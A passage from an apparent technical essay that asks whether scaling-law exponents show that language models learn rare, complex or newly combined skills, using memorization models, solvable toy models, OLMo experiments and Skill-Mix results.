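Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, worked the idea out in full for multitask sparse parity, an artificial problem that Michaud's team had introduced. Each input consists of a task label and a string of 32 zeros and ones. For each task, the answer depends on whether the number of ones in three fixed positions of the string is odd or even. The network has to learn which positions matter for each task. Each task counts as one skill, and the task frequencies follow a Zipf distribution.

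Their solvable model has the correct parity function for each skill built in. It only has to learn how strongly to use each function, and this strength is the product of two parameters. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why such a product makes learning abrupt. Each parameter grows faster the larger the other one is, so when both start small, a skill makes almost no progress for a while and then improves quickly. More frequent skills improve first, often long before the next ones start to. After it was calibrated on only the first skill, the solvable model predicted when an ordinary two-layer network with no built-in parity functions would learn the other four.

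With enough training time, the solvable model has a data exponent of $a/(1+a)$, the same as Hutter's learner, but its inductive bias is very different. The solvable model needs only one example of a skill to answer correctly on all of the roughly 4.3 billion 32-bit strings, while Hutter's learner would have to store each string separately.

We can put Hutter's learner on the same parity data. Each skill is now spread over $M = 2^{32}$ equally common items, so the error becomes

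$$\sum_k p_k\left(1-\frac{p_k}{M}\right)^n \approx \sum_k p_k\,e^{-p_k n/M},$$

where $p_k$ is the frequency of skill $k$. This is the earlier sum with $n/M$ in place of $n$. Given a long enough list of skills, the memorizing learner therefore follows the same power law, but needs 4.3 billion times as many examples to reach the same error. Until then it fails on almost everything.

So the learner with the perfect bias and the learner with none have the same exponent on the same data. If the exponent is meant to be the measure, this is a serious problem for the claim that a scaling law "quantifies" an inductive bias. The bias affects how much data a learner needs to reach a given error, and we can interpret that amount only if we know how many different inputs there are.

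The quantization model and the parity model also differ from Arora and Goyal's argument in that they assume skills with Zipf frequencies and derive the scaling law, rather than starting from it. If these models are right, we should expect a scaling law, but memorization also leads to one, so observing it doesn't show that they are right. Even a proof that language models learn this way wouldn't answer the question about combining skills, because every input in the parity problem needs exactly one skill.

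### Fixed features and random walks

Kernel regression produces a power law in yet another way. It predicts with a weighted sum of features that don't change during training, so the learner adjusts the weights but never invents a feature. The error splits into independent components, each of which shrinks at its own rate. Novikov writes the error after $t$ training steps as

$$\sum_i c_i\,e^{-2\eta\lambda_i t},$$

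where $\eta$ is the step size, $c_i$ is the initial size of component $i$, and $\lambda_i$ determines how fast it shrinks. The list of all the $\lambda_i$ is the spectrum. If the spectrum falls as $i^{-(1+a)}$ and the initial errors are in proportion to it, this is Hutter's sum again, with $2\eta t$ in place of $n$, and the exponent is again $a/(1+a)$. Maloney (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, solved a related model with random features. There, power laws in the data become power laws in the test loss, and the loss levels off where the power law in the data ends.

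Unlike Hutter's learner, kernel regression generalizes. It gives similar answers to inputs with similar features, which is an inductive bias, and it can be a good one if the features suit the problem. But kernel regression can't learn that pronouns or causes matter if no feature represents them, and its bias isn't the bias toward complex skills that Arora and Goyal mean.

Novikov adds a third way to get a power law, by averaging many exponential curves with suitably varied rates of learning. From these cases he concludes that the shape of a learning curve reveals little about the learner's internal structure. He also claims that the shape mainly reflects how often different situations occur. His model doesn't really support that stronger claim, since by his own account it leaves out generalization and the transfer of skills, two of the main ways learners differ.

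A power law in the loss doesn't even require data with rare items. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained two-layer transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next step of a random walk. The walk ran over about 8,000 points joined at random by about 50,000 links. Each step went to any neighbouring point with equal probability, and the data contained no power law. The loss still fell as a power of the amount of data, with an average exponent of 0.75, and as a power of model size, with an average exponent of 1.03. On the curves of loss against data, the power-law fit had about 1/24 of the squared error of the best exponential fit.

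This task doesn't require combining anything, because the next step depends only on the walker's current position. A learner therefore needs only a table of neighbours, which it could fill in by counting.

The same team then trained networks on progressively simpler text: real web text, text generated by small transformers, and finally text generated by a bigram model, which picks each token based only on the one before it. Bigram text has no pronouns to work out or argument to follow. Yet for the two-layer networks, the data exponent stayed near 0.5 from web text to bigrams. (They fitted each model size separately, so this isn't directly comparable with Chinchilla's 0.28.) The size exponent did change steadily as the text became simpler, so the curves carry some information about the data. But the data exponent can't be evidence of understanding, because it is nearly the same when the text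 contains nothing to understand.

### When the exponent depends on structure

The best argument that the exponent is informative comes from work on hierarchical data, in which sentences divide into phrases and phrases into words. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) used an artificial grammar of this kind in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*. A label at the top expands into a few symbols, each of those expands into a few more, and so on down to the visible tokens. Every symbol has several possible expansions, called rules, and at one level of the grammar the rule frequencies follow a Zipf distribution.

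They first trained image-style networks to predict the label from the tokens. The error eventually fell with the exponent $a/(1+a)$, the same as for memorization, even though the networks weren't memorizing, since whole inputs almost never repeat. With three levels, 25 symbols per level, 25 rules per symbol and two symbols per rule, there are about 150 billion possible inputs. By the paper's formula, the power law sets in once the number of examples is well above 15,625. The hierarchy therefore determines when the power-law decline begins, and the Zipf distribution determines how fast the error then falls.

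In next-token prediction, by contrast, the learner can work out the grammar from correlations between nearby tokens and the one it has to predict. With more data, it can detect correlations over longer distances and reconstruct deeper levels. In one experiment with transformers, the grammar had 32 symbols and eight rules per symbol, so each deeper level takes 64 times as much data and cuts the remaining excess loss to a quarter, which gives an exponent of one third. If the networks had only been memorizing common rules, this rate should have depended on the Zipf exponent of the rules, but it did not.

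*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) extended this reasoning to ordinary text, using two measurements. The first is how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance $n$ between them, which follows $n^{-\kappa}$. The second is how fast the next token becomes more predictable with more context. After $n$ tokens of context, the gap between the uncertainty about the next token and its floor shrinks as $n^{-\gamma}$.

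A corpus of $P$ tokens gives estimates of these correlations with a random error of about $1/\sqrt{P}$. The learner can therefore use correlations only up to the distance at which $n^{-\kappa}$ equals $P^{-1/2}$, so its useful context grows as $P^{1/(2\kappa)}$. Put that distance into the second measurement, and the excess loss falls as

$$P^{-\gamma/(2\kappa)}.$$

This exponent contains no constants fitted to the scaling curve. The prediction agreed well with the measured curves of small GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models on children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and on Wikipedia articles.

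The derivation assumes that the model quickly learns to use whatever context is within its reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect n-gram models (tables of short word sequences), kernel methods and shallow networks to fail at this, because the number of possible contexts grows so fast with length. If they are right, a model that follows the predicted curve must have an inductive bias that those methods lack, and its exponent is evidence of that bias. But the exponent has to be compared with two properties of the text, because a loss that falls as $P^{-0.28}$ may or may not be falling as fast as the text allows.

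This is also a weaker result than Arora and Goyal need. It concerns the efficient use of longer contexts, which may not involve combining skills. The team measured $\gamma$ from the losses of trained transformers, because direct counting is impossible for long contexts, so the prediction isn't wholly independent of the kind of network it describes. Every learner that uses its context well enough should have the same exponent, so we can't use the exponent to tell which of two good learners has the stronger bias.

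### Steps inside a smooth curve

The loss on single tokens might reveal learning behavior that averages hide. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens of held-out text across more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters trained on up to 300 billion tokens. The loss on a typical token stays level, drops within a fairly short part of training, and levels off again. For a given token, the drop happens at about the same time in runs with different random seeds.

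They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and called its midpoint the learning time. The number of tokens falls roughly as a power law as learning time increases. They then gave every token the same average drop in loss, so that tokens differed only in when they were learned. This reproduced the rate at which the total loss fell, and did so again when they varied the amount of data or the size of the model instead of the training step.

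When the team gave more weight to documents whose tokens a 290-million-parameter model was about to learn, the model's validation loss fell 11 percent faster. The learning times therefore reflect something real about the text, and the power law comes from their spread rather than from each token's loss falling as a power law.

But Hutter's learner has the same pattern. It fails on an item until the item first appears in training, then always gets it right, so each item has one sudden drop. Its error rate after $n$ examples falls as $n^{-b}$, so its learning times also follow a power law. A sudden drop on the token "mayor" could mean that the model has learned to connect the fear of violence with the city's side, or that it has memorized a common phrase. Telling these apart requires tests that change the phrase but still require the same skill.

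### How much of the test text is new

The memorizing learner does fail if nearly every test item is new, and Arora and Goyal's argument relies on this. Suppose an item is now a set of eight skills, and the learner gets the 20 billion training texts from the earlier example with 10,000 skills. If all sets are equally common, the corpus includes almost none of them, and the learner fails on almost every fresh text. Its curve stays flat until the number of texts approaches the number of possible sets, so it isn't a power law. A model that does well on such texts must be doing something other than memorizing.

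The result is the opposite if the sets follow a Zipf distribution with $a = 0.39$. After 20 billion texts, the learner has stored only about 36 million different sets, a tiny share of the possible sets. But these are the common ones, so only about 0.13 percent of new texts require a set the learner hasn't stored. For the argument to work, most of the combinations in the *test* texts must be absent from the training data, not just most *possible* combinations.

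Write $e$ for a model's error rate on fresh texts and $u$ for the share of those texts that need a new combination. Even if every mistake falls on a new combination, the model's success rate on new combinations is at least

$$1-\frac{e}{u}.$$

For the memorizing learner, $e$ and $u$ are equal at every stage, so its guaranteed and actual success rates are both zero. The evidence to look for is therefore an error rate below $u$, whatever the exponent. The table applies this to a model that gets 10 percent of fresh texts wrong. In the middle row, texts still mix skills at random, but nine draws in ten go to 50 common skills. About 43 percent of texts then take all eight skills from those 50. These skills form only about 540 million sets of eight, and the corpus includes nearly all of them.

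| How common the skill sets are | Share of fresh texts that need a new set | Minimum success rate on new sets |
|---|---|---|
| All equally common | practically 100% | 90% |
| Nine draws in ten from 50 common skills | 57% | 82% |
| Zipf distribution with $a = 0.39$ | 0.13% | none |

The argument holds even if skills are quite unequal, but it fails completely if a few combinations account for nearly all text. Ordinary text could lie anywhere between the second and third rows, and nobody can calculate $u$ without a list of skills.

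These figures overstate what memorization can do in one respect. A new text about a council meeting may need a familiar set of skills but consist of sentences that nobody has written before. Hutter's learner could use what it has stored only if something had already matched the text to the right set of skills, and he acknowledges that models that generalize need to group similar inputs in some such way. Low loss on text that doesn't repeat the training data is therefore evidence of *some* useful bias even when $u$ is small, but not evidence that the model can handle new combinations of skills.

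Low error on new combinations also doesn't show which rule the model has learned. The subject rule and the explanation rule for "they" agree on many sentences, so a test made up of those sentences can't distinguish them. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart cite experiments in which the training data fitted both a hierarchical grammar and a simpler one. Neither transformers nor the older recurrent networks consistently learned the hierarchical grammar.

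To infer a bias toward complex skills from a scaling curve, we would need to know how low the error is on questions that require those skills, how many of those questions involve skill combinations absent from training, and whether a simpler rule would give the same answers. We can't determine any of these from the exponent. The second is especially hard to determine for ordinary web text, but an experimenter who controls the training data can leave out chosen combinations and test only on those, which makes $u$ equal to 1.

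## Whether larger models are more biased toward rare and complex skills

Researchers can infer little about a learner's bias from the exponents of a scaling law, but they can train models of different sizes on the same data and compare what the models learn. Huang and colleagues argue that larger models do more than learn faster, because a small model would lack the rare and complex skills however much text it was trained on.

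### A gap that more data can't close

Scaling laws divide the gap in loss between a small model and a large one into a part that more data would close and a part that only more parameters would close. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the Chinchilla formula, with the constants Arora and Goyal print, gives an excess loss of 0.89, of which 0.54 comes from limited data and 0.35 from limited size. Chinchilla's excess loss is 0.25. Unlimited text would remove the small model's 0.54 but still leave it about 0.11 above Chinchilla. More data would therefore close most of the gap, but about a sixth of it would remain without more parameters.

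The same holds for any model below the threshold of about 3 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model is above the threshold, but it would need about 40 trillion training tokens to match Chinchilla. That is 28 times as much data as Chinchilla was trained on, and the training would take nearly three times as much compute.

The threshold depends heavily on the constants. Under Epoch AI's refit, Chinchilla's excess loss is 0.16 and the threshold rises to about 11 billion parameters, so the 7-billion-parameter model would not match Chinchilla's loss even with unlimited data. But some threshold exists under any formula that still has a size term when data is unlimited.

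Nobody can train a model on unlimited text to check this, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the power law may not hold in the limit. They use the argument only as motivation. Even if the formula holds, it doesn't show where the remaining 0.11 comes from. The small model might predict every token slightly worse, or it might fail completely at a few skills, and it takes experiments to tell which.

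### Which features a narrow model leaves out

Huang and colleagues built a mix of 32 regression tasks for which they could calculate the best solution at each model size. Each input is a list of random numbers, and each task is to compute certain weighted sums of them, called features, which no other task uses. The model compresses the input to $N$ numbers, which all tasks share, and computes each task's answer from those, so its width $N$ limits how many features it can keep.

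Write $\pi_k$ for the frequency of task $k$, and $\lambda_{k,j}$ for the amount of error on that task that feature $j$ removes. Leaving the feature out raises the average loss by

$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j},$$

which they call the feature's utility. They prove that the best model of width $N$ keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility.

Suppose there are only two tasks, one making up 95 percent of the examples and the other 5 percent, and that each task's features remove errors of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first five features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, while the rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05. A model of width four uses all its width on the common task and learns nothing about the rare one. A model of width five adds the rare task's best feature, which lowers the average loss by only 0.05 but removes more than half of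 the error on the rare task.

The trained models followed this rule closely, and their loss on each task matched the prediction. Task frequencies fell as a power of rank, and in one setting the rarest task made up 0.25 percent of the examples. In a simpler version, where each task has a single feature, a model of width $N$ learned almost exactly the $N$ most common tasks. Training normally lasted 100,000 steps, with new examples at every step. When the researchers extended it to a million steps for six of the widths, the error on tasks that hadn't fitted in the model stayed near that of a model that had learned nothing about them.

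This resembles the quantization model, in which a network learns the most frequently useful skills first. But the ranking isn't an inductive bias in the strict sense. Among models of width four in the example, the one that ignores the rare task has the lowest loss, so any learner that minimized the loss well would find it.

### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

The proof identifies the best solution for each width, but training may fail to reach it. For example, a single neuron might be used for both a common task and a rare one, which pull it in perpendicular directions. A rare example turns the neuron slightly toward the rare task, and each common example that follows shrinks that turn by a factor of about $1-2\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If $\eta$ is 0.01, about 82 percent of the turn remains after ten common examples, 13 percent after 100, and practically nothing after 1,000.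 If rare examples are that far apart, learning the rare task starts over with each one.

In a wide network, this overwriting fades as training goes on. Huang and colleagues prove that the common tasks' updates are at most proportional in size to the square root of their remaining error, so when the error falls by a factor of 100, the limit on the updates falls by a factor of 10. A rare feature can keep its place if its utility is higher than that of the weakest common feature the model is using, and this threshold is lower in a wider model.

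To isolate the effect, they withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then put enough examples of it into one batch to keep its overall frequency the same. Utility depends only on overall frequency, so the best solution is the same whatever the gap, and any effect of the gap comes from the training process. Models learned the rare task less well when the gaps were longer, and the decline was far steeper in narrow models.

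How strongly a model favors common skills depends on its size and also on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the parameters. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied two skills competing for the same parameters in a simple model with room for both. Under plain gradient descent, the time to learn the rarer skill grew in proportion to how much rarer it was. Under SignGD, which uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient, the rarer skill never took much more than twice as long as the common one. Adam, a common choice for training language models, fell between the two.

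### Rare tasks in real pretraining

Huang and colleagues then trained five ordinary language models with the openly published OLMo set-up. The models had roughly 4 million to 4 billion parameters and trained on up to 210 billion tokens of text. The researchers added examples of two artificial tasks that were unlikely to appear in the text otherwise.

Both tasks use 100 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary, each standing for a hidden number from 0 to 99. An example consists of two of these tokens and an answer. In the comparison task, the answer is one of two other tokens, depending on whether the first number is smaller than the second. In the example "address analyze pony", "pony" means true. In the modular-addition task, the answer is the token for the sum of the two numbers, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. There are 10,000 possible pairs, and the models trained on half of them.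 Testing them on the other half shows whether they learned the numbers and the rule or only memorized answers.

The frequency of task examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. At one per batch, a full run of about 50,000 batches includes each training pair about ten times. Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than smaller ones, and also answered the unseen pairs correctly. On modular addition, only the larger models trained with the more frequent examples showed grokking, in which a model first memorizes its training examples and much later begins to answer new ones correctly.

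The spacing of the examples mattered here too. Inserting 100 comparison examples every 100 batches led to a higher loss than inserting one in every batch.

The researchers also measured how closely updates from ordinary text aligned with the direction that would improve the comparison task, on a scale from −1 to 1, using only the neurons most involved in that task. The average was 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with a spread of 0.09, and almost exactly zero in the 1-billion-parameter model, with a spread of 0.02. The researchers attribute the small model's values to random collisions between ordinary text and the task. Because the average is positive, ordinary text didn't consistently push that model away from the task. The evidence for interference is instead the large variation between batches. Random directions also tend to be closer to perpendicular in higher dimensions, so we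 should expect some of this difference in any wider network.

The small models did better when the examples were more frequent, so their failures don't show that the tasks were beyond them. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding examples of a wanted skill could be cheaper than training a larger model. They also say their explanation is incomplete, since larger models can represent more and learn more from each example. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* mentions another theory, from a team at MIT, which ties scaling laws to how models store more concepts than they have dimensions.

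### Models of different sizes with the same loss

Huang and colleagues also used the OLMo runs to compare models at equal loss, plotting each model's loss on the comparison task against its loss on ordinary web text. With 10 to 100 examples per batch, models of all sizes followed roughly the same curve. With one example per batch, larger models had a lower loss on the task for the same loss on web text, and the smaller models levelled off one after another.

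This is an exception to the perplexity-capability correspondence, the claim that models with the same training data and the same loss have the same capabilities. The correspondence seems to hold for the more common tasks and fail for the rare one. A batch has about 4.2 million tokens, so guessing between the two answers once per batch would raise a model's average training loss by less than two ten-millionths, which no ordinary loss measurement would detect.

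But a larger model with a lower loss on the inserted task just fits that part of its training data better. To find an inductive bias in the strict sense, researchers need models that fit all the data equally well. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) came close to this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They generated the training text themselves, so they knew the true probability of every word and could train models until the loss was almost as low as possible. These models filled in hidden words instead of predicting the next one.

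Researchers pretrained models on text from a random grammar, then trained a simple classifier to recover a hidden grammatical symbol from a model's internal representation of a sentence. Among models with almost the same loss, scaling up improved the classifier's accuracy by 6.9 percent. The gain was 4.5 percent on text from a process that moves between hidden states, and 2.0 percent on text written by another language model.

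A larger model may have an advantage in this test because its representation gives the classifier more numbers to work with. Comparing two transformers of the same size, 235 million parameters, avoids this problem. The team trained one normally and gave the other an additional objective designed to make its representations less useful. Their losses were 3.204 and 3.206, but on one grammar task the classifier's accuracy was 49.2 percent for the normal model and 42.3 percent for the other. A lookup table of the exact probabilities, which has the lowest possible loss, scored 39.7 percent. So ordinary training has an inductive bias toward useful representations over others that would predict the text just as well.

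Liu and colleagues explain this by the flatness of a solution, meaning how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. Under some assumptions about the shape of the loss, they prove that the randomness of gradient descent moves a model toward flatter solutions even after its loss has stopped falling. A large network can compute the same function as any smaller one, for example by setting its extra parameters to zero, so its flattest solution is at least as flat as the small network's. On the grammar data, their measure of curvature fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as the models grew, while accuracy rose from 40.4 to 50.5 percent.

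They also worked out what the flattest solution does in a small example. Each training sequence has equally many opening and closing brackets, with one bracket hidden. A network can find the hidden bracket by counting the others, which takes two neurons, or by combining many random features that happen to give the right answers. Both methods get every training sequence right. The flattest network counts, so the bias in this example is toward a simple, general rule, which also works on sequences in which the brackets don't balance.

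These results come from simplified text, and the team notes that training on real text until the loss reaches its minimum is currently too expensive. While the loss is still falling, the larger models' advantage might be smaller or have other causes.

Architecture can also affect performance at equal loss. Liu and colleagues cite a finding by Tay and colleagues that a narrow, deep transformer performs better on other tasks than a wide, shallow one with the same pretraining loss. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which the exponent relating loss to compute varied considerably with the kind of data but only weakly with architecture and training method. If changing the architecture changes which solution a model finds but hardly changes its exponent, the exponent is a poor measure of the model's bias.

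### Bounds that tighten as models grow

Finzi and colleagues themselves ask why larger models don't overfit. Their theorem limits how much higher a model's loss would be if someone kept every context in the training data but drew a new next token for each from the true distribution. In simplified form, the limit on this gap is

$$C\log V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + Q.$$

$V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $C$ is roughly the compressed size of the model divided by the number of training tokens. $\Sigma$ measures how widely the loss varies from token to token. $Q$ is the rise in loss from rounding the parameters so that each takes only a few bits. (Strictly, the theorem applies to a rounded and slightly smoothed copy of the model.)

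With 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, three bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, the limit is about 1.8. A model with a training loss of 2 would have a loss of at most 3.8 on the new tokens, compared with about 11 for random guessing. The limit is loose but still informative for a network with billions of parameters.

As models grow with the same ratio of data to parameters, $\Sigma$ and $Q$ shrink. The researchers confirmed this on the Pythia models, whose training data and intermediate versions are public. But the largest terms depend on $C$, which stays constant if each parameter is counted as a fixed number of bits. So they also estimated how much information each model had absorbed by adding up how far its loss during training exceeded its final loss. This estimate grew roughly as the square root of model size. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much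 data, would hold only about three times as much information, and $C$ would fall. This method gives a looser limit than counting bits at the sizes tested, but should give a tighter one somewhere above 20 billion parameters.

Larger models absorb more in total but less per training token, which fits the idea that they find shorter descriptions of text. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain why this happens, since their estimate takes the shape of the loss curve as given.

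The theorem also doesn't distinguish such a model from one that memorizes. Hutter's learner, which stores every example, passes this test perfectly because a stored item has the same label when it is drawn again. The learner fails only on new items, and the theorem covers only contexts from the training data. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether a larger model handles a new combination of skills.

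### When rare items are missing from the data

A larger model can learn rarer skills only if the data include them. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when models train on text from other models. Such text tends to lack rare items, both because programs for generating text often exclude unlikely tokens and because the model writing the text learned from a limited sample that didn't include the rarest items.

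They applied this to Hutter's learner. If the training data contain only the $K$ most common items, but the test items follow the full Zipf distribution with $p_i \propto i^{-(1+a)}$, the error after $n$ examples is, up to constant factors,

$$n^{-a/(1+a)} + K^{-a}.$$

The second term doesn't shrink with more examples. If $a = 0.39$ and the training data include only the 10,000 most common items, the learner fails on about 2.2 percent of draws however long it trains. With the full data, its failure rate would drop below 2.2 percent after about a million examples.

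In a version with limited memory, the error has a third term that depends on capacity. A larger model reduces that term but not $K^{-a}$, so the curve flattens even though the learner hasn't changed.

Dohmatob and colleagues trained transformers to calculate the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. A transformer trained on correct examples learned new divisors in bursts, starting with common ones such as 2 and 3. A transformer trained on another model's answers failed to learn some of the divisors that model had learned.

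Adding a little original data helps, but the benefit can come late. In the theory, if a share $\pi$ of the examples comes from the full distribution, the error stays level until the total number of examples reaches the order of $K^{1+a}/\pi$, then falls again. With $K = 10{,}000$ and 2 percent original data, that is roughly 18 million. When the team repeatedly fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on generated text, mixing in 2 percent of the original text greatly reduced the damage. Adding only the very rarest items doesn't work in the theory, because the learner still has no examples of the items between the cutoff and the new data.

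### Rare, complex and absent skills

There is better evidence that scale helps with rare skills than that it helps with complex ones. In their main regression experiments, Huang and colleagues made all 32 tasks equally complex, with five features accounting for about 90 percent of what there was to learn in each. In further experiments they varied this number from 2 to 12, but they made the most common task the simplest and the rarest the most complex. If a narrow model failed on the rarest task, the cause could therefore be the task's rarity or its complexity.

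Those experiments did show that frequency alone doesn't determine the order in which features enter. A feature of the most complex task entered before some lesser features of more common tasks, as its utility predicted. This happened because the first feature is equally strong for every task in this set-up, but later features are stronger for more complex tasks. Complexity therefore raises the utility of the later features, although the model needs more features to complete the task. If a complex task spread a fixed amount of signal over more features, each would have a lower utility and would enter later. So whether narrow models neglect complex skills depends on what makes those skills complex.

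In the OLMo runs, the researchers varied only task frequency, because they found the complexity of a natural task hard to define. To show how a model's internal features depend on its size, they inserted the comparison task at a frequency of about two in a million and modular addition at nearly 8,000 in a million, which suggests that addition needed far more examples. But two tasks are too few to tell how complexity and size interact.

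Calling the regression result "a bias toward complexity" is also misleading, because every model in that theory ranks the features in the same order, from most to least useful. A wider model keeps all the features that a narrower one keeps, plus the next most useful ones. At a fixed size, a model favors features of common tasks, and it favors simple tasks because they need fewer features. This preference is weaker in larger models, but it doesn't reverse.

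Arora and Goyal's claim, however, is about combinations that never appear in training. If a model had to learn each combination as a separate feature, an absent one would have zero frequency and therefore zero utility, so even a wider model wouldn't learn it. Scale can help only if the model builds the combination from features it learned on other examples. The larger OLMo models did something like this when they compared or added pairs of tokens they had never seen together, having learned each token's number from other pairs. But all the test pairs in a task follow one rule, so they don't test whether a model can combine two rules it learned separately.

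## Tests on skill combinations absent from training

A test of Arora and Goyal's central prediction has to combine different skills, and a success supports the prediction only if that combination was absent from training. To show a special ability to combine skills, a model's success rate on the combination also has to exceed the product of its success rates on each skill, which is the rate expected if the skills were independent. If scaling produces this ability, larger models should do better on the same test.

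### Writing with random skills

Arora, Goyal and colleagues designed *Skill-Mix* with the theory in mind. They listed 101 language skills, all with a Wikipedia entry or listing, so that the skills would appear in any model's training data. They also listed 100 fairly rare topics, such as beekeeping and dueling. For each question, they drew $k$ skills and one topic at random, then asked a chatbot to write at most $k-1$ sentences about the topic that showed all the skills. The prompt defined each skill and gave an example, and the chatbot could revise its first answer.

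One question asked for a text about dueling that used a metaphor, self-serving bias, everyday physics and a statistical syllogism, which argues from what is usually true to a single case. GPT-4's duelist begins, "My victory in this dance with steel is as certain as an object's fall", which covers the metaphor and the physics. He then uses the syllogism to claim that he is nimble because most renowned duelists are, and shows self-serving bias by saying that only uneven ground could defeat him. When the researchers tried some four-skill questions themselves, they needed more than seven minutes for each.

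A text earned full marks if it showed every skill, stayed on topic, made sense and kept to the length limit. The team collected three texts for each combination and had GPT-4 grade each text three times. The table gives the percentage of combinations whose best text earned full marks.

| Model (2023) | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
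| GPT-4, harder version | 95 | 66 | 48 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | – |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion parameters | 28 | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion parameters | 22 | 5 | 2 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | 5 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

The harder version of the test left out the 17 most common skills and gave no point for a skill if the text mentioned it by name, because a model could seem to use a skill just by naming it. On its own, the rule against naming skills lowered GPT-4's score on five-skill combinations from 36 to 24 percent.

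The scores also depend on the grader. LLaMA-2 70B gave its own texts full marks on 40 percent of four-skill combinations, while GPT-4 gave those texts full marks on none. The two graders were much closer on GPT-4's texts, at 57 and 52 percent. Human graders aren't an obvious improvement. When five language researchers graded the same texts, their scores differed from one another about as much as their average differed from GPT-4's scores.

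The three LLaMA-2 models shared their training data, so they give the cleanest comparison of sizes. The larger models did better at combining two skills. The team writes that this holds for any fixed number of skills $k$, but in their results the 13-billion-parameter model beat the 70-billion one at three and four skills. When they stopped giving points for skills that an answer mentioned by name, the two models tied at 1 percent on three skills and zero on four.

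These scores can't test the predicted doubling of combination size. The 70-billion-parameter model is ten times larger than the smallest, but all three trained on 2 trillion tokens. By the Chinchilla formula, the largest model's excess loss should be only about 30 percent lower than the smallest's (0.23 instead of 0.33), so the theory would predict combinations about 1.4 times as large. Scores of 5 percent and below are too low to show that difference.

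The task also differs from the theorem's, which is answering questions on ordinary text. *Skill-Mix* tests writing, and the models it tests have had further training to follow instructions. It also draws all skills equally often instead of as often as people use them. A low score wouldn't refute the theorem, because a model could understand a red herring and still fail to fit one into a sentence about beekeeping. A high score would still show that the model can combine skills, as long as it wasn't repeating text from its training data.

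### How many of GPT-4's combinations were new

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training data, so the *Skill-Mix* team estimated how often a random combination would occur in RedPajama, an open text collection of 1.2 trillion tokens, or at most 50 billion sentences. The team had GPT-4 check thousands of random three-sentence samples for skills and topics. After removing the common skills, they concluded that the average skill appears in at most 1.44 percent of such samples and the average topic in at most 0.22 percent.

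Write $p_s$ and $p_t$ for those two frequencies and $L$ for the number of sentences. If skills and topics occur independently, the average number of passages in the collection for each combination of $k$ skills and a topic is at most

$$p_s^k\,p_t\,L.$$

For five skills this comes to about 0.07, so the collection can include at most 7 percent of the combinations. GPT-4 earned full marks on 12 percent in the harder version. Even if it succeeded on every combination in the collection, the remaining 5 percentage points must come from combinations outside it. That is about 43 percent of its successes, though the team claims only "more than 1/3".

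This estimate is sensitive to its assumptions, including the size of the training data. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) assumes 2 trillion tokens, which raises the limit to 11 percent. Arora assumed about 10 trillion in his talk on the theory. The table shows the resulting limits if the larger collections resemble RedPajama.

| Assumed training tokens | Five skills: highest share already seen | Minimum share of GPT-4's successes that are new | Six skills: highest share already seen | Minimum share of GPT-4's successes that are new |
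|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 trillion | 7% | 43% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 2 trillion | 11% | 5% | 0.2% | 98% |
| 10 trillion | 57% | none | 0.8% | 90% |

At five skills, the guarantee that GPT-4 succeeded on some combinations absent from its training data barely holds if that data had 2 trillion tokens, and fails at 10 trillion. Sampling error could also undermine it, because the 12 percent success rate comes from at most 100 combinations and the true rate could easily be 6 percent. At six skills, the guarantee holds despite both problems. GPT-4's training data would have to exceed roughly 100 trillion tokens before the successes behind its 8 percent rate could all be on combinations it had seen.

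But a combination here means a set of skills *and* a topic. Without the topic, the same formula allows an average of 31 passages for each set of five skills, and about 0.45 for each set of six. GPT-4 succeeded on far fewer than 45 percent of the six-skill combinations, so the estimate can't show that any of the skill sets was new. It may be that GPT-4 had seen the six skills together and only had to apply them to dueling. (If knowledge of dueling counts as a skill, which Arora and Goyal's loose definition permits, then the whole combination is a new set of seven.)

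The remaining assumption is that skills occur independently of one another, which the team checked only for pairs. If rhetorical skills tend to appear in the same speeches and essays, RedPajama contains more five-skill passages than the formula gives, but those passages cover fewer distinct sets of skills. The estimate could therefore be too high or too low.

### Learning to combine skills from examples

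Zhao and colleagues gained more control by choosing the models' training data. They divided the 101 skills by category into 53 literary and rhetorical skills for training and 48 held-out skills, such as logic, common sense and reasoning about other minds. GPT-4 wrote the training texts, and the team kept the 13,957 that received full marks. About 4,000 of these showed a single skill from the full list. The rest combined two or three of the training skills, so the held-out skills appeared only one at a time.

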